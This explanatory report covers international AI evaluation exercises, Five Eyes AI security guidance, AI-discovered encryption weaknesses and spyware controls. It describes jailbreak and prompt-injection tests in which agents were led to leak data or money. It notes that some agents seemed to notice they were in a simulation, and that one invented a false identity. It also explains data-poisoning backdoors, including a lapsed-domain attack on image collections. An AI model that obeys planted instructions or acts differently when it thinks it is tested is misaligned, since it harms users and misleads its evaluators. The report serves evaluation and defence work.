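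Llama scored 82.7 on this benchmark in the American team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 73.3 in the British team's. The British and Singaporean teams both gave the model basic instructions, but the Singaporeans added four examples. The Americans had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do with skilled help. If a government required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, Llama would need them under the American result but not under the British one. For dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually more important, because a determined attacker would also work on refining the instructions.

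Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had written the reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### What translation and an AI judge do to a score

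Native speakers had a large part in the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The members translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and also tested in English. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. A third model, the *judge*, labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language did the same.

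Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The most striking gap was in Japan's own run, where attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

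Some of these differences came from translation. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canadian reviewers found another problem, in prompts about using T.S. Eliot's poems without permission. The copyright had expired in Canada, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

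The results also depended on whether an AI or people judged the answers. The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge rejected 41, and the humans rejected those 41 and 40 more. An institute would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable if it relied on the judge, or about 80% if it relied on people. The harmful answers that the judge missed most often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the real gap could be larger.

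The United States took no recorded part in the multilingual half. The UK led the cyber half and ran Mistral Large on two hacking benchmarks, one of them French. The United States and Singapore contributed advice and analysis. The members published these details on February 10, 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

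### The Paris summit and a test without the United States

An international AI summit opened in Paris the same day. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed its non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the declaration did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or give enough attention to national security.

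Neither refusal changed anyone's membership of the Network. But the United States was the only member that took no part in the third joint test, which the members published in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver. Nobody has published a reason, though politics is a likely one. The American institute had also become CAISI only in June, which probably made it harder to plan a joint project.

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction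 to send away private data or money. The rest were vague or carried a hidden risk, such as posting prepared tweets, one of which contained a password.

The larger of the two models behaved acceptably in 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one in 23%. These figures are low partly because the scoring counted some incompetence as failure, such as when an agent could not work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave with real accounts and money. One of them complied with a request to invent a false identity while advising that such "simulations" be used responsibly.

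Judging AI agents was harder than judging answers. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter.

For the cyber half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on 79 generally easier tasks called Intercode. They varied one setting at a time to see which affected the score. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's word choices more random, lowered one model's score but not the other's. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. This suggested that it needed more tokens, but doubling the allowance barely improved its results.

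Repetition mattered much more. Each model tried each task ten times, and one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others. An institute that counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds would report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts. Both methods are defensible, since an attacker may need to succeed only once and a company relying on an agent needs it to work every time.

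CAISI did contribute something indirectly, because the testers used its published version of Cybench.

### A new name and a British coordinator

CAISI hosted the network's next US meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members confirmed the new name, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. Another, more practical reason for the change was that neither the American nor the British institute still called itself a safety institute.

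In February 2026 the members published eight practices they had agreed on, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is finding the best a model can do or copying ordinary use. They should check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should describe each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in language non-specialists can follow, and consider how a model performs in other languages and cultures.

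Much of this is standard scientific practice, but the joint tests show why the members wrote it down. In those tests, three teams got different scores on school mathematics and resolved the differences only after reading each other's transcripts.

The members also listed five questions that they had not settled:

- Does an evaluation need a *risk model*, a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm?
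- What should evaluators test first when money and staff are short?
- How much should they publish about methods that could help someone misuse AI?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including the software around the model?

The testing bodies published their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. It is for *third-party evaluators*, testers who work for neither the developer nor the customer, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and find bugs.

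Three members also published their own answers to open questions. Singapore's institute described how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding material such as datasets on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision their results could change. The Seoul announcement listed no such answers on risk models or report templates. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

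American influence is easier to see in these documents than in the later tests. The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's document on evaluation practice, and CAISI said that the February consensus reflected many of its existing projects. CAISI has orders to secure American dominance of international standards, and it made good progress toward that goal in a few meetings.

### What CAISI and UK AISI each want from it

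CAISI and UK AISI describe the Network in very different terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI aims to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. UK AISI, writing about the same eight practices, says that countries need shared ways of understanding AI systems to "build trust and support confident adoption".

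The difference matters little for deciding how a program should pick out a model's answer. The Network's guidance also seems unlikely to do much against authoritarian governments, since they can read it too. CAISI may mean that the United States wants its methods to become the norm before Chinese methods do. That would be a reasonable but competitive aim, and Kenya or France might not share it. The British wording is friendlier but also commercial, since "adoption" means more people and businesses using AI.

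CAISI published its description on February 13, 2026, a few days before the next international summit, in New Delhi. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But this time the United States was among the more than 80 countries, including the UK and China, that endorsed the summit's declaration, which imposed no obligations on governments or companies. By then, the United States seems to have been willing to accept international texts and technical cooperation as long as no international body had a say over American AI.

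### Did the Network drop safety?

The new name can be read as a sign that the members gave up on safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change more mildly, as a move away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". The counterargument is that measurement is what governments can still agree on, and that they must be able to measure a risk to manage it.

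There is some support for both. The network focused mainly on measurement from the start. The pilot, under the old name and a Democratic administration, tested school mathematics and reading comprehension, and was openly not looking for "safety-oriented results". The two later exercises, on jailbreaks, fraud, leaks and hacking, were much closer to safety, and the members had published both months before they changed the name. The United States also stayed in the network when it was renamed, though its refusal in Paris had put its membership in some doubt. The network would have been less useful if it had kept its old name and lost the country with most of the leading developers.

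In 2024 the founders promised a shared approach to assessing risk and a research programme on synthetic content, but neither appears in the announcements from San Diego or Seoul. The members have published no joint test since July 2025. Most significantly, they haven't settled the question about risk models, which is whether a test should have any stated connection to harm. The eight practices would help two institutes agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but not decide whether 60% is too many.

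The reply correctly describes what governments can agree on, but as the critics say, this is less than the founders set out to do. The change of government in Washington had more to do with this than the new name did.

### Who runs the tests, and what developers owe them

Member countries don't all have the same influence. Adan and colleagues looked at who designed each joint test and who ran the models. The UK and Singapore did both in all three tests, while the United States did both only in the pilot. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agents exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests.

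Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not give a country the ability to test AI for itself. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The AI judges' errors partly support this argument, since the errors were worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice them had little control over the scoring. But money doesn't fully explain which countries ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running them either, and the published reports don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to. Dividing the work also avoids having ten countries each run the same test.

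Developers have no obligations to the Network. The models named in its tests all had public weights, so the testers didn't need any company's permission. Members can get unreleased models only through their own arrangements, such as the voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI or UK AISI. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, but those powers come from the EU's AI Act, and the office can't transfer them to other members, such as Japan or Kenya. When the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI, the Network's coordinator, the Network had no way to get them.

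## Five Eyes cooperation on AI and cybersecurity

Four members of the testing network, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, also belong to the Five Eyes with New Zealand. The five countries' intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s. Their public work on AI is security advice, which their cybersecurity agencies write and publish together. Most of the rest is secret, but some of it became public in December 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

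### From code-breaking to public advice

*Signals intelligence* is information that a government gets by intercepting communications and, often, breaking the codes that protect them. British and American code-breakers worked together during the Second World War. On March 5, 1946, the two countries' signals intelligence boards agreed to keep cooperating in peacetime, in a document later known as the UKUSA agreement. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Neither Congress nor Parliament voted on the agreement, and the governments published its text only in 2010.

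Under the UKUSA agreement, each side agreed to give the other its intercepted messages and its code-breaking methods and results, and to keep exceptions to an "absolute minimum". Each also promised not to work with a third country on signals intelligence without the other's consent. That rule helps explain why close allies such as Germany and Japan may learn of a threat later than the Five Eyes countries do.

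Signals intelligence agencies also protect their own governments' communications, because breaking into systems teaches them where systems are weak. In four of the five countries, the national cybersecurity agency is part of the signals intelligence agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The United States splits the job between the NSA and CISA, a civilian agency.

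For decades the Five Eyes agencies shared threat intelligence mainly with each other and their own governments. But private companies run many of the power grids, phone networks and data centers that attackers target, and few of their staff are cleared to read classified reports. In September 2020 the five countries published a joint advisory on finding hackers in a network and removing them, and they have issued many more since. A joint advisory also saves a company with offices in Sydney and Toronto from reconciling two sets of advice.

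### The joint guidance on AI

| Date and title | Signed by | Written for | Main advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | 23 agencies from 18 countries, led by the British NCSC and CISA | Developers of AI systems | Build in security from design to daily operation |
| April 2024, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA, CISA, the FBI and the agencies of the other four countries | Organizations running AI that someone else built | Isolate the system, check it before use, guard the weights |
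| May 2025, *AI Data Security* | NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies | Organizations that train AI or feed it their own data | Record where data came from and detect any changes |
| December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Agencies of all five countries, Germany and the Netherlands | Operators of power stations, water plants and factories | Keep people in charge and be able to run without AI |

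The 2023 guidelines have the broadest scope and the widest range of signatories, including Chile, Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. They cover four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies ask developers to take responsibility for their customers' security, for instance by making the safest settings the default.

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center led the 2024 guidance, which is for organizations that run an outside developer's model on their own computers or in a private cloud. The agencies advise these organizations to ask the developer for a *threat model*, which describes the attacks the system is likely to face, and to run the system in an isolated environment. They also recommend keeping the model's weights in separately protected storage to guard against theft.

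*Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water plant. An AI system's mistake in these settings could injure people. In the December 2025 guidance, the agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They suggest sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that it doesn't need permanent access to that network. They also say that operators should keep a person responsible for decisions and be able to switch to manual control.

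Much of this advice is ordinary cybersecurity, such as limiting access, installing updates and keeping logs. That is sensible, because someone who wants to steal a company's model will probably try stealing an employee's password before attempting a more sophisticated attack. The AI-specific advice mostly concerns training data, model weights and the difficulty of predicting what a model will do.

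### How the guidance deals with poisoned training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. This can create a backdoor, where the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, an insurance company might use a large public collection of images to train a model that assesses photographs of damaged cars, and an attacker might want the model to approve any claim whose photograph shows a certain sticker.

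An attacker may be able to change the pictures in a public image collection without breaking into anything. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the websites close over time, and anyone can buy their lapsed domain names and put different pictures there. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two well-known collections for about $60. That is about 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million.

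To counter this attack, the May 2025 guidance recommends that the people who compile a collection publish a *cryptographic hash* of each item, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If someone changes even one pixel, the calculation almost certainly gives a different string. The insurance company recalculates the hash for each picture it downloads and discards any that don't match. This catches swapped pictures, but a picture that was already poisoned when the compilers first saved it will pass.

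For that reason, the agencies also advise the company to use sources it trusts, record where its data came from and check for anomalies before training. Staff who revise the data should add a digital signature, which proves who approved the new version. If an intruder then changes the files without the signing key, the change will be detectable.

The problem is harder to catch once the company has trained the model. The 2024 guidance also recommends checking signatures and hashes on the model's files, but these checks only detect tampering after the files were signed. If the poison was in the training data, the files will pass even though the model is compromised. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to find the problem unless the testers happen to include the sticker. The remaining defences are monitoring the model's decisions, keeping older versions to return to, and having a person check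 unusual claims.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that filtering alone is a weak defence against poisoned training data. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might need more documents. But an attacker apparently doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, so using a bigger data set doesn't dilute the attack.

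The measures that confirm where data came from are therefore probably the most valuable. They are also the hardest to apply for a company that buys a finished model, because it usually can't see the training data. It can ask the developer for assurances but has no easy way to check them.

### The warning of June 2026

On June 22, 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement to company boards and executives. They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Six officials signed the statement, one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two from the United States. All except CISA's acting director work for signals intelligence agencies.

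CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* and Stanciuc's (2026) *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away* both reported that the agencies had warned that models capable of serious harm were "months away" from public release. The official statement is about how soon AI would change cybersecurity, and it contains no forecast of any release. The pace of that change also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders learn to use the models.

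New Zealand's NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), said the agencies issued the warning because AI can find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. The agencies cited no incidents, test results or figures. They may well have had classified evidence, but readers could not check the claim for themselves. Some public support for it came a month later, when Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI.

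Speed matters because attackers can use a software repair, known as a patch, to find the flaw it fixes. Once a company publishes a patch, they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack organizations that haven't installed the patch. If this takes them two weeks, an organization that patches within ten days is fairly safe. If AI cuts the work to a day, the same organization is exposed for nine days.

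The leaders asked organizations to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten control over who can access what
- rehearse their response to a break-in.

They admitted that none of this was new. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour on their networks.

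*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quoted executives of two security companies who welcomed the statement and agreed about the danger. Check Point's executive called for an international coalition, and Absolute Security's called for AI-powered defences. Both firms sell security products, so their agreement is weak evidence. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies also warned that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of these companies have better information than the public, but some also have a commercial interest.

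The Financial Times complained that the agencies had described an arms race without making clear what Western governments were doing to make their countries safer, as Berger (2026) noted in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. The criticism is fair, because all five practical steps in the statement are for organizations to take. Berger also raised civil libertarians' fear that governments could turn AI security tools against journalists and dissidents. The timing was also awkward, because the agencies urged companies in all five countries to defend themselves with AI only days after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models.

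### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. The widely used RSA method, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor them, so governments had already begun moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different problems. In 2026 it turned out that AI could also threaten some existing methods.

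On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds*, an article by Matishak and Martin (2026) on the news site The Record. But the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

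The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the British NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment and described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026). An Australian agency and eight large technology companies joined the calls for a faster switch, as reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

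On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in algorithms while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before it told the UK government. Whitehouse also declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

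Some private companies also learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA's guidance only partly matches that advice. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, without describing any as broken, but suggested that RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys might serve as a stopgap.

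The secrecy caused some confusion because, two days before the American announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. If the NSA's warning had been about that attack, moving quickly to those standards might have been a mistake. Whitehouse ruled out a link between the two on December 3, and the companies did so two days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

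### Why the advice differed

The NSA's call for urgency and Britain's reassurance can both be right, because they were mainly for different people. The NSA was addressing operators of classified and military networks, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Under a rule proposed by the Canadian researcher Michele Mosca, it is already too late to protect some secrets if the years they must last plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until someone can break it. A military plan that must stay secret for 25 years, on a network that takes five years to upgrade, is at risk if anyone can break its encryption within 30 years, whereas few people need their card payments to stay secret for that long.

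Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and did not think criminals could exploit it. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish upgrading, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, plan to finish their own upgrades in the first half of 2027. Their schedule is perhaps the best public clue to how seriously they take the threat, though young technology companies can also upgrade faster than a government.

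### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The companies want to give defenders time to act before attackers can repeat the discovery. A published method would help attackers immediately, while some organizations need years to replace their encryption. Asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA. Intelligence agencies also commonly withhold information because it could reveal their sources or capabilities.

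The secrecy probably harmed defenders less here than it would have with an ordinary software flaw. Defenders can't fix an ordinary flaw without knowing which program has it, but the remedy for these weaknesses is the move to post-quantum methods that governments were already recommending. The secrecy mainly makes it harder to set priorities, since a bank with thousands of systems would like to know which ones to upgrade first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, had openly described attacks on two other algorithms because those attacks did not affect any system in use. The companies seem to be consistent in keeping more secret when real systems are at risk.

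Outside experts can't check a weakness that nobody will describe. Gutmann's *On the persistence of lachrymatory lupines in cryptography* compared the week's two scares to crying wolf. The NCSC's confirmation makes complete scepticism hard to justify, but the NCSC is a close partner of the NSA. The NSA and the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, also break codes and could benefit from a weakness that only they knew about. But the NSA and the NCSC publicly urged people to abandon vulnerable methods, which works against that interest.

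Washington's control over such research may also be growing. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". According to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency has not confirmed or denied earlier reports that it asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that such research should continue because slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

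### Voluntary advice and unequal access

The five agencies' signatures do not make the joint guidance binding. Each government decides separately whether to write parts of it into law or into its contracts. There is little public evidence of how many organizations follow the AI guidance, or whether those that do suffer fewer attacks. In October 2026 Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, called the AI industry's own voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

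Encryption is a more encouraging example. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. This is probably more because a few large companies changed their browsers and servers than because thousands of organizations read official advice. The agencies would probably also achieve more with their AI guidance by persuading the main developers to make safe settings the default, as they asked in 2023, than by writing to every company that uses AI.

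The partnership is also hard to oversee from outside, because the reporting rules for American non-binding instruments exempt those made under intelligence authorities. Congress and the public therefore can't use those rules to see what the five countries have agreed about sharing information on AI threats. Membership does not guarantee access to everything. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, even though Britain is the NSA's oldest partner.

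Countries outside the Five Eyes have less to rely on. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported on December 7 that European officials and researchers feared having to depend on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems were secure. Some European governments may have received private warnings through NATO or direct contacts with Washington. But signing the 2023 and December 2025 guidance gave Germany's agency no right to the classified information that the five share.

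## Joint promises to limit spyware and surveillance exports

The Five Eyes agencies can build their own tools for breaking into phones and computers, but most governments have to buy commercial spyware. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and then gives the buyer access to calls, emails, location records and chats in encrypted apps.

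Governments have used spyware and other surveillance tools against terrorists and drug traffickers, but also against journalists, dissidents and each other's officials. In March 2023 the Biden administration disclosed that at least 50 US government employees abroad had been targeted. That month, the United States and its partners adopted three linked, non-binding texts: one on exports of surveillance technology, one on spyware, and one on governments' own use of surveillance.

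### What the three texts ask of governments

The text on exports came from the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which began in December 2021 at the first Summit for Democracy, hosted by President Biden. By March 2023, 24 governments had subscribed, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and all the Five Eyes countries, according to Thompson Hine's *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issue Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023).

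Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published the full text of the *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*. Subscribers promise to "make efforts to ensure" that their laws can control sales of *dual-use* technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) to buyers who might use it for serious human rights abuses. They also promise to share information about risky technology, ask buyers for assurances against misuse and resale, and make exporters disclose enough for officials to judge the risk.

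Suppose a French company wants to sell a phone-tracking system to a foreign interior ministry. Under the code, French officials should find out how the ministry would use the system and seek a promise that the ministry won't pass it on. If they refuse a licence, they can explain their concerns to the other subscribers. But the code doesn't list forbidden products or buyers, and it doesn't stop a German competitor from getting a licence for the same sale. To match the code, the United States amended its export regulations to mention the protection of human rights expressly, which gave officials a clearer basis for blacklisting companies (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct*, 2023). AI chips come under separate controls.

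Eleven governments issued the spyware statement in March 2023. UK government's *Efforts to counter the proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware* records that Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined a year later, and by September 2024 there were 21 signatories. In the *Joint Statement on Efforts to Counter the Proliferation & Misuse* (2024), they commit to five things:

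- setting up "robust guardrails" for any spyware they use themselves
- preventing exports to buyers who are likely to use the technology for malicious hacking
- sharing information on how spyware spreads and who misuses it
- working with companies and civil society groups
- bringing in more governments.

The signatories do not promise to stop buying spyware. Israel, where NSO and several of its competitors started, has not signed. Neither have Italy and Greece, which have both had major spyware scandals.

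The third text is *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The United States chaired the coalition that year, and all 36 members agreed to the principles. ICNL's document of the same title lists eight more countries that took part, including Albania, Bulgaria and Iceland.

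These principles cover AI in the most detail. They address internet censorship, AI video surveillance, and the use of big-data tools to single out dissidents or minorities. On video, the concern is that governments may use AI to "persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis". Under the principles, police should use facial recognition, and other tools that identify people by their bodies or voices, only when this is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances". Governments should also test automated systems for bias, keep people in charge of oversight, log how officials use the technology, and offer a remedy to anyone whose rights they violate.

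This allows a lot of mass monitoring, because a government can pass a law that supplies the legal basis. Under the principles, surveillance must comply with international human rights law, but no body checks whether it does. The principles don't mention spyware by name, and they apply to it mainly because the signatories of the spyware statement also promised to implement them, "where applicable and subject to national legal frameworks".

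### The American measures behind the promises

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 on March 27, 2023, three days before the spyware statement. The order bans federal agencies only from using spyware products that carry certain risks, although it is often described as a ban on spyware. The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) sets out two tests for these risks.

A product may fail the first test, on security, if a foreign government has used it to get into US government devices, or if the vendor keeps the data it collects without permission or is controlled by a foreign spy service working against the United States. It may fail the second, on abuse by foreign governments, if any of them has used it, or anything else from the same vendor, to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. Selling to governments that systematically repress their people also counts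 against a vendor.

An agency that wants to buy spyware must first consult a classified assessment, which the director of national intelligence updates twice a year. Before the agency can use the product in operations, one of six senior officials, such as the attorney general or the secretary of homeland security, must certify that the product doesn't pose a significant risk of either kind. The agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and waits up to seven days. In extraordinary circumstances, one of the six officials can waive the prohibition for up to a year.

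The abuse test is the strictest part, because a vendor can lose American business over what its other customers do. But agencies must also consider whether the vendor has dealt with the problem, for instance by cancelling a contract. Testing and research are exempt. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that the order also does not cover spyware the government makes itself, or purchases by state and local police.

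The other measures put pressure on the companies and the people behind them.

| Measure | What it does | Who has faced it | Who can lift it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist | Sellers need a licence to supply the company with American technology | NSO Group, Sandvine | Four departments acting together |
| Treasury sanctions | Freeze any property within US reach and bar Americans from doing business with the target | The Intellexa group and people tied to it | The Treasury |
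| Visa restrictions | Keep people linked to spyware abuse out of the country | Individuals, usually unnamed | The State Department |

On March 5, 2024, the Treasury imposed its first financial sanctions over spyware on two people and five entities tied to Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the spyware Predator. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) states that customers had used the technology to target Americans, including government officials and journalists. That September, the Treasury sanctioned more people and a company in the British Virgin Islands that had handled tens of millions of dollars for the group. Nextgov's *US levies more sanctions on members of global spyware vendor nexus* (2024) describes that round and dates the visa policy to February 2024.

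### NSO Group after the blacklist

The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021. It said the company had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. The listing made it harder for NSO to get American technology and discouraged banks, investors and customers from dealing with the company, but it did not ban any sales of Pegasus.

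One effect came the next year, when the American defence contractor L3Harris's talks to buy NSO's technology collapsed after the Biden administration warned of "serious" security risks. Israel's defence ministry must approve every NSO contract, so US officials feared that Israel could learn what American agencies were doing with the software. NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, its chief executive testified, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025).

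The blacklist probably contributed to those losses, but NSO had other problems. A few months before the listing, a group of news organizations published a long series on abuses of Pegasus. The company also had large debts and was fighting a lawsuit from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $167 million for hacking more than 1,000 people through WhatsApp. A judge later cut the punitive damages to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO has appealed. The ban could hurt the company more than the damages, because its product gets into phones through popular apps.

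NSO has spent almost $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020. In May 2025 its representatives had a meeting scheduled at the White House, but officials cancelled it when they learned the company wanted to get off the blacklist. The officials told the Post they had no plans to delist NSO or rescind the executive order.

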